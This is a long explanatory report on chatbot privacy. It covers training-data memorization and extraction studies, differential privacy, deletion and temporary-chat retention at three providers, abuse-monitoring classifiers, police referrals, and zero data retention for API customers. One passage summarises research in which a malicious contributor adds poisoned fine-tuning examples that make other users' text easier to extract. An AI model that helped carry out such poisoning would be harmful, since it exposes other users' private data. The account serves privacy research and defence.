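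Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million short passages, going through them once. They then tested whether the model could complete each passage exactly, excluding any it could already complete before fine-tuning. The model memorized 4.09% of the passages (about 40,900) when they came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 0.015% (about 150) when they came from ordinary web text.

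Borkar and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that making a model ten times larger multiplied the memorization rate by 2.5 to 7, depending on the data.

The researchers got the 4% figure by supplying the first 50 tokens of each passage, so it does not mean that a stranger could read one chat in 25. They attribute much of the memorization in chats and emails to duplicated and templated text, so the administrator's one-off account of a medication error is probably safer than the average passage. A hospital whose staff paste the same discharge form into a chatbot every day is at greater risk, because the model may memorize the form and any details in it that never change, such as a consultant's name and direct line.

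An attacker can also extract training text from a fine-tuned model without knowing how the passage begins. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models with three passes over about 5,000 mathematics and coding questions. They recovered about 2% of the questions almost word for word, seeing only the models' answers. When a malicious contributor added 50 examples designed to make the other questions leak, the rate rose to 8.8% in one experiment and 5.9% in another. In a service that trains on its users' chats, one user could therefore make other users' text easier to extract. But these experiments used small datasets of exercises, and a commercial provider's training data is far larger and more varied.

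The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports a 2024 study that found minimal evidence that models memorize data from this stage, although they usually retained text they had memorized during fine-tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models reproduced questions from reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. The probability that the model would write some training questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

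Barbero and colleagues also argue that comparing texts letter by letter undercounts memorization at least tenfold, because a model may reproduce a training example with small changes. They compared meanings instead. One of their matches had the same question as the training example but several different numbers in the multiple-choice options. That is a leak for a developer who wants to protect valuable training questions, but a patient's record number with four wrong digits is not a leak, so the higher count is little evidence of how often models reveal identifying numbers.

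Memorization also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models are highly resistant to data extraction after fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Users can't tell which technique a provider uses to fine-tune models on their chats.

### Names and addresses

A model can give a person's correct email address without having memorized it. If a hospital's addresses all follow the pattern first name, dot, surname, the model can apply that pattern to the person's name.

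Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested how much of the apparent leakage comes from clues in the prompt. They prompted models whose training data is public for email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Nearly all the successes occurred when the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one or two digits different from the phone number. Once they excluded those cases, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

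This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated the risk. But the models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models leak more. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models of up to 671 billion parameters on emails that a US regulator had released from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They excluded every address that someone could guess from the person's name. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still produced 15.5% of the 200 remaining addresses. It produced none of 100 invented addresses, so it was recalling the real ones, not guessing.

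The Enron emails have circulated for two decades and probably appear many times in training data, so a model would retain much less from a single chat. Still, the experiment shows that models sometimes memorize personal details.

### Defenses before and after training

Providers can reduce the risk at several points, and OpenAI's August 2025 overview describes most of them. The company avoids sources that mainly collect personal data, removes duplicates, masks personal information, and separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before training on them.

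Removing duplicates targets the main cause of memorization. If five staff members paste the same incident report, a program that compares documents should detect the near-identical copies and remove four. The last copy stays in the training data, and the program may miss a version that a nurse has rewritten in her own words.

OpenAI also uses a program called Privacy Filter, which finds names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details and masks them before training. It uses language models to judge context, so it can keep a scientist's name in a biography but mask a private person's contact details. OpenAI reports that it has higher precision than leading alternatives, meaning that a larger share of what it masks is personal information. The patient's privacy depends on recall, the share of personal information that the program finds, and the overview gives no figure for it. If a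 million chats each named one patient and the program found 99% of the names, the other 10,000 would go into the training set. Even if the name is masked, a colleague might recognize the patient from the ward, the date and the type of error.

Borkar and colleagues propose predicting which passages a model will memorize and removing them before it does. Their program calculates how poorly the model predicts each passage and how quickly the model learns it. Removing the passages ranked riskiest cut memorization substantially and left the model almost as capable. The method predicts memorization much better for web text than for chats. On one model, the riskiest 1% of web passages included 95% of those the model later memorized, while for chats even the riskiest 10% included only 38%.

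After training, a provider can teach the model to refuse requests for private information, or check its answers before users see them. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped reciting the Harry Potter novel at the end of the first chapter. A check for exact copies is easy to evade, since a model can change a few words. To block a patient's name, the provider would also need to keep a list of names to block, which is the kind of record the patient would want deleted.

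### What differential privacy guarantees

Unlike these measures, differential privacy sets a firm limit on what someone can extract, because it caps how much any one training record can change the resulting model.

For any possible outcome, such as a model that reveals the patient's surname, it requires that

P(outcome, training with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, training without it) + δ

and the same with the two cases swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how much difference the record can make, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. To meet the requirement, the training program limits how far any one record can push the weights, and then adds random noise that hides what remains of the push.

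In September 2025, Google released a model trained this way. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is long enough to hold the whole incident report.

With ε = 2, the multiplier e² is about 7.4. Suppose a stranger who asks a model thousands of questions would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the patient's surname if the model had never seen the report. If the model did train on the report, the chance is at most 7.4 in 1,000, whatever the stranger asks. The guarantee is weaker against membership inference. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the report was in the training data could become at most 88% sure, because odds of 1 to 1 can grow to 7.4 to 1. Real attacks would probably reveal less.

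Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If the patient's report appears in five sequences, the limit becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. The VaultGemma report states that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model for Google Research, explain that it responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They add that protecting all of a user's text together would be better when the data clearly belongs to particular users. Even that would not fully protect the patient if five staff members each pasted in the report, because the text would belong to five users.

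Google tested its differentially private model on about a million passages from the training data and detected no memorization. However, the model performs about as well as an ordinary one from five years earlier. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Google model of the same size scored 40%. It has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. These limitations may be why OpenAI doesn't list differential privacy among its safeguards.

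A developer could apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on chats, which should reduce performance less than applying it throughout training. That would protect those chats, but it would not erase anything the model had memorized earlier.

### Why unlearning is a poor substitute

A patient who finds out too late might ask the provider to make the model unlearn the report. But a model trained to refuse questions about the report may still contain the information.

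Zhang and Mireshghallah found that DeepSeek-V3.1 would give 15.5% of the Enron email addresses. After they trained it further on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, it gave 37%. A smaller model went from 0.5% to 5%. The researchers were not testing an unlearning method, and all of their evidence concerns one company's email addresses. But the experiment shows that a model may hold information that it rarely gives out, and that unrelated training can make it give out more of it. So if a provider asks a model for the patient's name and gets no answer, the model may still hold the name.

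The provider also has to know what to remove, so the patient would have to supply the details she wants forgotten. Leaving the report out of the training data avoids both problems.

### Can text kept out of training still leak?

The argument for opting out is that a model can only reveal text it trained on, and the opt-out keeps a user's chats out of training, so nobody can extract those chats from the model.

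The claim that a model can reveal only what it trained on is nearly true. Luo and colleagues found that a model can guess email addresses well if it has the pattern, but such a guess would be just as good if a user's chat had never existed, so it does not leak the chat. The model may also repeat private text that the Memory feature has put into a prompt, but that text comes from the provider's storage, not the weights.

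The claim that the opt-out keeps chats out of training is weaker, because the opt-out has exceptions and other copies of the report may exist. A model could memorize the patient's name from a colleague's chat, a software vendor's files or a newspaper story about the hospital.

Chats could also influence later models indirectly, through synthetic data. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it increasingly uses its own models to write training data for later ones. Suppose the administrator allowed training in 2025 and opted out in 2026. The 2026 training set might contain none of her chats but include text written by a model that had trained on them. Barbero and colleagues generated about 930,000 examples from a fine-tuned model and used them to train another model, which did about as well on most tests as one trained on the original examples. The tests measured skills, though, and nobody has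 shown that even one patient's name can be passed on this way.

A provider could also have a model rewrite real chats into new training examples. If it did this with opted-out chats, it might argue that it had not trained on the chats themselves. A hospital negotiating a contract should therefore ask for terms that cover both its conversations and any data derived from them.

If no copy of the report and nothing derived from it enters training, the model is exactly as likely to reveal the patient's name as if the report had never been written. In differential privacy terms, ε is zero, a guarantee that no filter or unlearning method offers.

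### Has it ever happened?

The research literature on extraction appears to contain no documented case of anyone extracting another user's chat from a commercial model. Mireshghallah and Li discuss laboratory studies of such leaks but give no example from a commercial service. A case that only journalists covered might be missing from this literature.

The lack of known cases of models repeating users' chats is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers confirm that they have extracted training text by matching it against a copy, which they can do for novels and web pages but not for other people's chats. If ChatGPT used a real patient's name from someone's chat in a made-up story about a hospital, the person reading it would probably assume the name was invented, and the patient would never hear about it.

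Even so, the experiments suggest that for a report pasted only once, extraction from the model is among the less likely ways for the patient's name to get out. An attacker would need to know roughly what to ask for, get past the model's refusals, and recognize the right answer. Extraction is more likely when many employees paste the same text repeatedly, or when a provider has fine-tuned a large model on chats.

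Mireshghallah and Li call the danger of models repeating their pre-training data "overrated", especially for text that appeared in that data fewer than four times. They surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 48% concerned leakage of training data. Another 44% concerned the exposure of chats, and mostly studied cryptographic and similar technical protections against it. Only 2% dealt with the risks from AI agents that can read private files and send messages.

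The number of papers on a subject doesn't measure the harm it causes, and this one is a position paper. But the paper makes a reasonable case that greater harms than memorization come from companies that collect and keep more data than users realize, from breaches and court orders, from agents that pass private data to outsiders, and from models that can work out personal facts about someone from scattered public information.

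## Deleted and temporary chats, and who may read them

When the administrator deletes her chat about the medication error, it disappears from her sidebar at once, but OpenAI may keep the text for up to 30 more days, and in some cases much longer. Mireshghallah and Li complained in October 2025 that users could delete chats "only on paper", partly because of the 2025 court order to preserve deleted chats. Most of the ordinary exceptions they listed still apply, though one of the retention periods has since changed.

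### What providers mean by deletion

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from the user's history immediately and erase it from their storage within 30 days. The user can't recover it in the meantime, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore it either, even though the company still has it.

The 30 days start when she deletes the chat, so if she leaves it in her history for a year first, the text may exist for 13 months. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation doesn't start the 30 days, because OpenAI keeps archived chats like any other saved chat. If she uploaded the hospital's incident guidelines to a project or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one task), OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes the file, the project or the GPT, and then takes up to 30 days to erase them.

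OpenAI keeps a deleted chat longer than usual if it has to for security or legal reasons, and it gives no maximum period. It also doesn't promise to erase a chat that it has already de-identified and disassociated from the account. De-identification means removing names, account details and similar markers so that a record no longer identifies a person.

Under the second exception, cutting the link between a chat and an account hides the administrator's identity from OpenAI's staff, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from finding the copy when she presses delete. The help page doesn't explain whether OpenAI also removes the names of other people in the chat, such as the patient.

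Anthropic's exceptions are more specific. It sets fixed retention periods for chats that its safety systems flag and for chats that users rate. It may also keep any chat to comply with the law, resolve disputes or enforce its usage policy, and it may keep anonymized or de-identified data for research.

Google is the only one of the three that automatically deletes saved chats by default. As of August 2026, it deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. Users can also delete chats by hand, but this doesn't remove copies that human reviewers have read or anything Gemini has saved in another Google service. Google keeps some records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Google can take up to two months to complete an ordinary deletion.

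### Temporary chats

OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, so it may last about as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes the day she starts it.

Before sending the first message, she can choose whether to personalize the chat, which lets it use her saved memories, custom instructions and plugins. The chat creates no new memories either way. If she saves it afterwards, it becomes a regular chat, and OpenAI may then train on it if her account allows training.

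Temporary chats also have two gaps that matter in a workplace. If a user opens a custom GPT that sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data for more than 30 days and use it for other purposes. In an Enterprise workspace, the employer may be able to retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through OpenAI's compliance interface, even if the organization has set a different retention period. For example, if a nurse uses a temporary chat in such a workspace to ask about her own illness, her employer may be able to read it even though it doesn't appear in her sidebar.

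Anthropic calls its version incognito chat and does not train on these chats, even for users who have otherwise allowed training. Its retention page lists no separate period for them, so users should assume that the rules on flagged chats apply.

Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, attached to the user's account. It uses up to the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its answers and keeps the rest partly in case a system fails. It doesn't train on these chats, but reviewers may read them to protect Google, its users or the public. Google has a three-year retention rule for reviewed chats and lists no exception for temporary ones, so a temporary chat that is reviewed could apparently be kept for three years.

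### One conversation at three companies

Suppose the administrator pastes in the report on December 1, 2026, and any flag, review or rating happens the same day. The table gives the latest date each company would still hold the text under its current rules, in each of seven situations.

| What happens to the chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saves it and never deletes it | No end date | No end date | June 1, 2028, by default |
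| She deletes it on December 15 | January 14, 2027 | January 14, 2027 | About mid-February 2027; backups until about mid-June |
| She makes it temporary or incognito | December 31, 2026 | No separate date | December 4, 2026 |
| She allows training | No end date for de-identified copies | December 1, 2031, de-identified | As for a saved chat |
| Safety systems flag it | No end date if needed for security | Text: December 1, 2028; scores: December 1, 2033 | No end date if needed for security |
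| A reviewer reads it | No separate date | No separate date | December 1, 2029 |
| She rates an answer | No separate date | December 1, 2031 | December 1, 2029 |

A chat can be in several of these situations at once, and deleting it doesn't cancel the longer periods for flagged, reviewed or rated chats. The latest date that applies is therefore usually the one that matters. If she deletes a Claude chat that Anthropic has flagged, it disappears from her screen, but the company may still keep the text until December 2028.

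Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years, according to its current help page. Mireshghallah and Li give ten years, as did an older version of that page, but in August 2025 Anthropic announced that a new five-year period would apply to feedback.

If a Claude user allows training on her chats and later turns it off, Anthropic promises to leave both her earlier and her new chats out of future training. OpenAI promises this only for new conversations.

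### From a score to a banned account

Abuse monitoring, which starts with software, creates the longest exceptions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

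A classifier typically scores each message, for instance from 0 to 1, in categories such as violence or self-harm, and flags any score above a threshold set by the provider. Suppose the threshold for self-harm is 0.8 and the incident report, which describes a patient who received too much morphine, scores 0.4, so the software doesn't flag it. If the administrator then adds that the patient had told a nurse he wanted to die, the score might rise to 0.85, and the software would flag the report as a possible emergency even though she had only made it more complete.

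Anthropic may keep a chat for two years if its automated system flags the chat as a violation, whether or not a person agrees. Under this rule, a mistaken flag can extend retention by itself. Anthropic may also keep the scores for five years after the text is deleted. This metadata could show that an account sent something in December 2026 that looked like self-harm, and if the software was wrong, no text would be left to show it.

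Next, a person may read the chat. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged message, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time", so they may read the rest of the chat and perhaps other chats. The company limits this access. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or send the case on for a closer look.

If OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offense, it may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was also planning to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person.

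Monitoring no longer depends on single messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for spotting risk that emerges over time, and the company had already explained that a pattern across several conversations can be more worrying than any one message. This probably catches dangerous people whom a message-by-message check would miss, but it also means that an innocent chat can come under suspicion because of what the same person typed last week. On a shared ward computer where everyone uses the same account, someone else might have typed it.

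### How many flags are wrong

Nearly all messages to chatbots are harmless, so even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms. The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and people send a billion of them:

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms

Suppose that people also send 10,000 dangerous messages and that the classifier catches 90% of them, or 9,000. About one in 112 of the 1,009,000 flags would then be real. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, checking them all would take more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts.

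The provider could raise the threshold. If this reduced false alarms to 100,000 and the dangerous messages caught to 6,000, about one flag in 18 would be real, but the classifier would miss 4,000 dangerous messages instead of 1,000.

A second automated check can remove some false alarms before anyone reads them, and OpenAI uses reasoning models, possibly for this purpose. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A passage from a crime novel that fools the first may well fool the second, because both react to the same words.

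False alarms also affect some users more than others. A psychiatric nurse summarizing what a patient said about killing his brother might set off a violence classifier every week, and so might a defense lawyer or a person describing abuse by a former partner. Providers don't publish their false-alarm rates, so users in these groups can't work out how often a reviewer reads their chats.

### When providers contact the police

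A provider may also go to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet this standard even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess hard cases.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, Rijo reports, citing an OpenAI post of October 30. The post didn't include figures for earlier quarters or the number of referrals that led to charges. Even if the number of users were still 700 million, as in August 2025, this would be about one referral for every 3.5 million users. For nearly all users, a reviewer is much more likely than a police officer to read their chats.

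The total is still much larger than the 28 emergency requests from governments that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. So OpenAI seems to volunteer information in possible emergencies far more often than governments ask for it.

A Florida case shows how a referral works. After a breakup in March 2026, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill her, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which in May passed two months of chats to the county sheriff. Deputies checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her, and then arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation, under a deal that spared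 him prison and a felony conviction on his record.

The case for referral is very strong here because the threats were specific, the woman didn't know about the plans in the chats, and independent evidence confirmed the danger.

The other recent cases are harder to judge. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, a case OpenAI's post linked to. The farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The file in the Florida case also contained only the user's side. Without the replies, a detective can't easily tell whether the chatbot was helping someone write a story or encouraging a real plan.

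Anthropic also reports users to law enforcement. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements, and human reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the woman faces a felony charge and later said she used AI like a "diary".

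Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The test it describes for emergency requests from police is stricter, requiring a danger of death or serious physical injury. As written, the company could volunteer information about a threat to a building even if that threat did not meet its test for an emergency request.

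Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticizes Anthropic for making two referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. One concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), published by the San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, counts at least nine police reports by Anthropic in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats in Claude chats. According to the article, Anthropic identified the user in some cases even though its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. Like anyone who receives a threat, a company may report it to the police, but unlike an ordinary person, Anthropic also holds the sender's private conversations.

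US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI mostly does not call the police about self-harm. ChatGPT points adults to crisis lines, and in April 2026 the company planned to let them name a trusted contact it could notify. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent in rare cases, after a human review. In its 2025 overview, it also mentioned giving emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager.

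### Too much surveillance or too few warnings

Many users first learned about police referrals in 2025, when OpenAI mentioned them in a long post about mental health. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described an angry response. Storyboard18 reported a fear of swatting, in which someone makes a false report so that armed police go to an innocent person's home. An attacker who got into someone's account could in principle do this by typing threats into it. Human review offers limited protection, because the reviewer sees only the messages sent from the account.

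The Chinese technology site Huxiu raises a subtler objection in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), arguing that people who know a company may report them will censor themselves, so those who most need help may stop describing their thoughts. The article compares this to the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court ruled in the 1970s that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. But a therapist has training, a license and a continuing relationship with the patient, while a chatbot provider has only a classifier and a reviewer who has never met the user. US law allows providers to disclose chats in an emergency but doesn't require it, so each company sets its own standard.

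The opposite criticism comes from Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a person who later carried out a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The person kept access to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

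O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if it found it today. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that the company now faces many lawsuits over its failure to report the shooter, and faults it for giving few details about how its system works. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI employees had warned internally about similar failures. This is weak evidence on its own, though it fits what O'Leary admitted.

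The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for looser criteria, but it can't show how loose they should be, because it concerns one person now known to have been dangerous. In 2025 the reviewers saw that account among others with violent content, and some of the other users were presumably angry, ill or writing fiction. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI now refers wrongly for each attack it helps to prevent. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. To support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots, OpenAI's October post links to two news stories.

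### Why providers keep a copy at all

If a provider erased every chat right after answering, it could still run a classifier on each message as it arrived, but it could not go back to earlier messages. A reviewer who opens a flag an hour later needs the surrounding conversation to tell a threat from a quotation. Someone may also spread a dangerous plan over several days in messages that are each harmless alone. A user who appeals a ban needs the company to have a record of what he wrote. The Florida referral relied on two months of messages.

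These are good reasons to keep a copy for a while, but they don't establish how long. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. If Google can protect its users in three days, OpenAI needs another reason to keep chats longer. Slow-moving cases might be one. Google may also save a separate copy of anything suspicious before the three days are up.

Providers can also argue that briefly keeping a copy of every chat does little harm, because software alone checks almost all the copies. That seems right for a chat about a holiday, but not for flagged chats, which providers keep longest. Flags go to conversations about violence, sex, drugs and suicide, the subjects people most want to keep private. OpenAI's own data indicate that more than a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide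 weekly*). If even a small fraction of these conversations were flagged, the provider would hold records of many people's worst moments and keep them longer than their ordinary chats.

Mireshghallah and Li object that the classifiers behind these exceptions use "opaque criteria", so a user can't tell in advance which chats the provider will keep. OpenAI warns people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, and Google gives similar advice. The hospital administrator can follow this advice by leaving out the patient's name, but a person who wants to talk about suicide can't, because the subject itself is sensitive.

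A provider could reduce the problem by keeping only the conversations it flags and erasing each one as soon as a reviewer dismisses the flag. In the hypothetical example, this would erase the million false alarms, but the provider would also lose the record of any conversation that a reviewer dismissed by mistake. Some business customers already have contracts that exempt them from routine storage, so keeping a 30-day copy of everything is not technically necessary. But a provider knows who those customers are and can hold them to a contract, which is much harder with hundreds of millions of consumers.

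## Zero data retention for business customers

Some business customers have contracts that exempt them from routine storage, an arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) also promises eligible API customers that OpenAI staff can't review their prompts or answers. The hospital administrator could benefit from ZDR if she stopped pasting incident reports into ChatGPT and instead used a reporting tool whose vendor had such a contract with OpenAI.

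OpenAI's developer documentation of November 2026 defines ZDR as excluding customer content from OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs and ignoring instructions to save an answer. The Responses API, through which developers send a prompt and get an answer, normally saves each response for at least 30 days so that later requests can refer back to it. Developers can turn this off, and OpenAI treats it as off for ZDR customers whatever setting they choose.

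ZDR does not change the API's other features, and many of them store data.

### Similar terms with different effects

A vendor might mention any of these arrangements when a hospital asks about storage.

| Term | What OpenAI promises | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Not to train on API content unless the customer opts in | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and anything its features save |
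| Modified abuse monitoring | To leave content out of the monitoring logs | Anything its features save, including responses |
| ZDR | To leave content out of the logs and ignore instructions to save responses | Data that ineligible features save |
| Data residency | To store content in a chosen region | The same copies, in that region |
| Enterprise Key Management | To encrypt saved data with keys the customer controls | The encrypted copies |

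OpenAI promises every API customer by default that it won't train on their data, so a vendor that offers only this promise adds nothing to the default and makes no commitment about storage. If the vendor's programmer forgets to turn off saved responses, OpenAI keeps the summary of the patient's case for at least 30 days under modified abuse monitoring, but doesn't keep it under zero data retention.

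Data residency concerns where data is stored and, in some regions, where it is processed. A Canadian hospital can have OpenAI store its text in Canada, but as of November 2026 OpenAI runs its models regionally only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI may therefore process the hospital's text elsewhere and hold it there temporarily. Residency doesn't cover account data, usage statistics or other metadata. Customers outside the United States need approval for ZDR or a similar control before they can have residency, so they often have both, which probably adds to the confusion between them.

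US hospitals also need a business associate agreement, the contract that health privacy law requires with companies that handle patient information. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, administrators of eligible API organizations have been able to accept the standard agreement in their settings since October 5, 2026. The standard agreement doesn't include ZDR, and OpenAI retains patient information under some of the arrangements it allows for customers who have signed an agreement.

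### Who can get it

OpenAI has to approve each ZDR customer. The customer accepts extra requirements, including responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that personal accounts, free or paid, have never had ZDR. Their nearest equivalent is temporary chat.

Approval for sensitive work doesn't include zero data retention. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, security teams approved to use the company's less restricted cyber models must arrange retention terms separately.

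A customer with ZDR may not have it for every project. OpenAI lets an organization turn ZDR on for all its projects or only for some, and an individual project can opt out of the organization's setting. A vendor could therefore have ZDR for its main product but not for the pilot version that the hospital is testing.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers can have zero data retention (ZDR) in their API workspaces, in the coding tool Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ordinary Claude chat application on an Enterprise plan has standard retention. An administrator at a hospital whose programmers have ZDR in Claude Code may wrongly assume that it also covers what she types into the chat window of the same account.

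### What OpenAI keeps under ZDR

In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed 28 API endpoints, the addresses to which software sends different kinds of request. Thirteen of them were eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Even eligible endpoints can retain some data temporarily.

| What remains | For how long |
|---|---|
| Uploaded files, vector stores, saved conversations, agent sessions, batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them |
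| Files that a tool writes while running code | Until the tool's container expires or the customer deletes it |
| Encrypted prompt cache | Up to 24 hours |
| Audio answers | One hour |
| Answers produced in the background | About 10 minutes |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No period given |
| Metadata | No period given |
| Data sent to outside tools | The outside company decides |

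These features need permanent copies to work. A vector store, for example, has to keep documents so that a program can search them by meaning. The service also keeps files permanently unless the developer sets an expiry date.

Some customers may have left data in OpenAI's Assistants API, which kept conversations until the customer deleted them. OpenAI shut the API down on August 26, 2026, but its documentation still lists undeleted Assistants data as retained indefinitely. A vendor that built its tool on the API in 2024 may want to ask what happened to the old threads. OpenAI released the Agents API in beta two weeks after the shutdown. Like the Assistants API, it keeps data until the customer deletes it and is ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR). An agent that resumes a task days later needs a record of where it stopped, so vendors that move from simple summaries to agents may find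 that ZDR covers less of what they do.

The short-lived copies are mostly for speed. A developer can ask OpenAI to produce a slow answer in the background and check back later, so OpenAI writes the result to disk for roughly 10 minutes. The prompt cache, which holds a model's reusable intermediate results, may not last the full 24 hours for ZDR customers, because in May 2026 OpenAI made 24 hours the default only for organizations without ZDR. ZDR customers can't always choose a shorter period, since the API returns an error if a developer requests memory-only caching with GPT-5.5.

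The exception for images exists because the law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files as they arrive and keeps any flagged image for a person to review, even under ZDR. This will rarely matter to an accounting firm, but a pediatric ward that sends clinical photographs could set off a false alarm, and an OpenAI reviewer would then see a patient's photograph.

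Zero data retention excludes only content from the logs, so OpenAI could still keep metadata such as a request's classifier score for self-harm. System data, which doesn't count as customer content, also includes the schema, the template a developer gives the model to fill in. A field label such as "date of fall" is harmless there, but one containing a patient's name would not be.

A developer can connect a model to another company's server, such as a drug database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anything the model sends to that server comes under the other company's retention policy. Live web search carries a similar risk, because the model may put details from the report into a search query. OpenAI's business associate agreement does not cover live search, but OpenAI allows a version that uses only stored web pages if the project and the organization both have ZDR.

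### The same report through two features

Suppose the vendor has zero data retention (ZDR), and the administrator submits her 400-word report at 9:00 on December 1, 2026. The vendor could have built the tool in either of two ways.

In one version, the software puts the text of the report directly into a request to the Responses API, and OpenAI returns the summary a few seconds later. OpenAI writes nothing about the patient to the monitoring logs and does not save the response, even if the programmer left saving turned on. An encrypted cache may last until 9:00 the next morning, after which OpenAI should hold only metadata.

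In the other version, the software uploads the report as a file, adds it to a vector store so that managers can search past incidents, and then requests the same summary. OpenAI still keeps the text out of its monitoring logs. But it keeps the file, including the patient's name, and the vector store until the vendor deletes them, even if that takes years.

The administrator sees the same paragraph on her screen either way, and the vendor can truthfully tell the hospital that it has a zero data retention agreement. A hospital would learn more by asking which endpoints the tool uses and when the vendor deletes the files. Managers could still search past incidents if the vendor had sent the text in the request and kept the searchable archive on the hospital's own servers.

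### The dispute of 2026

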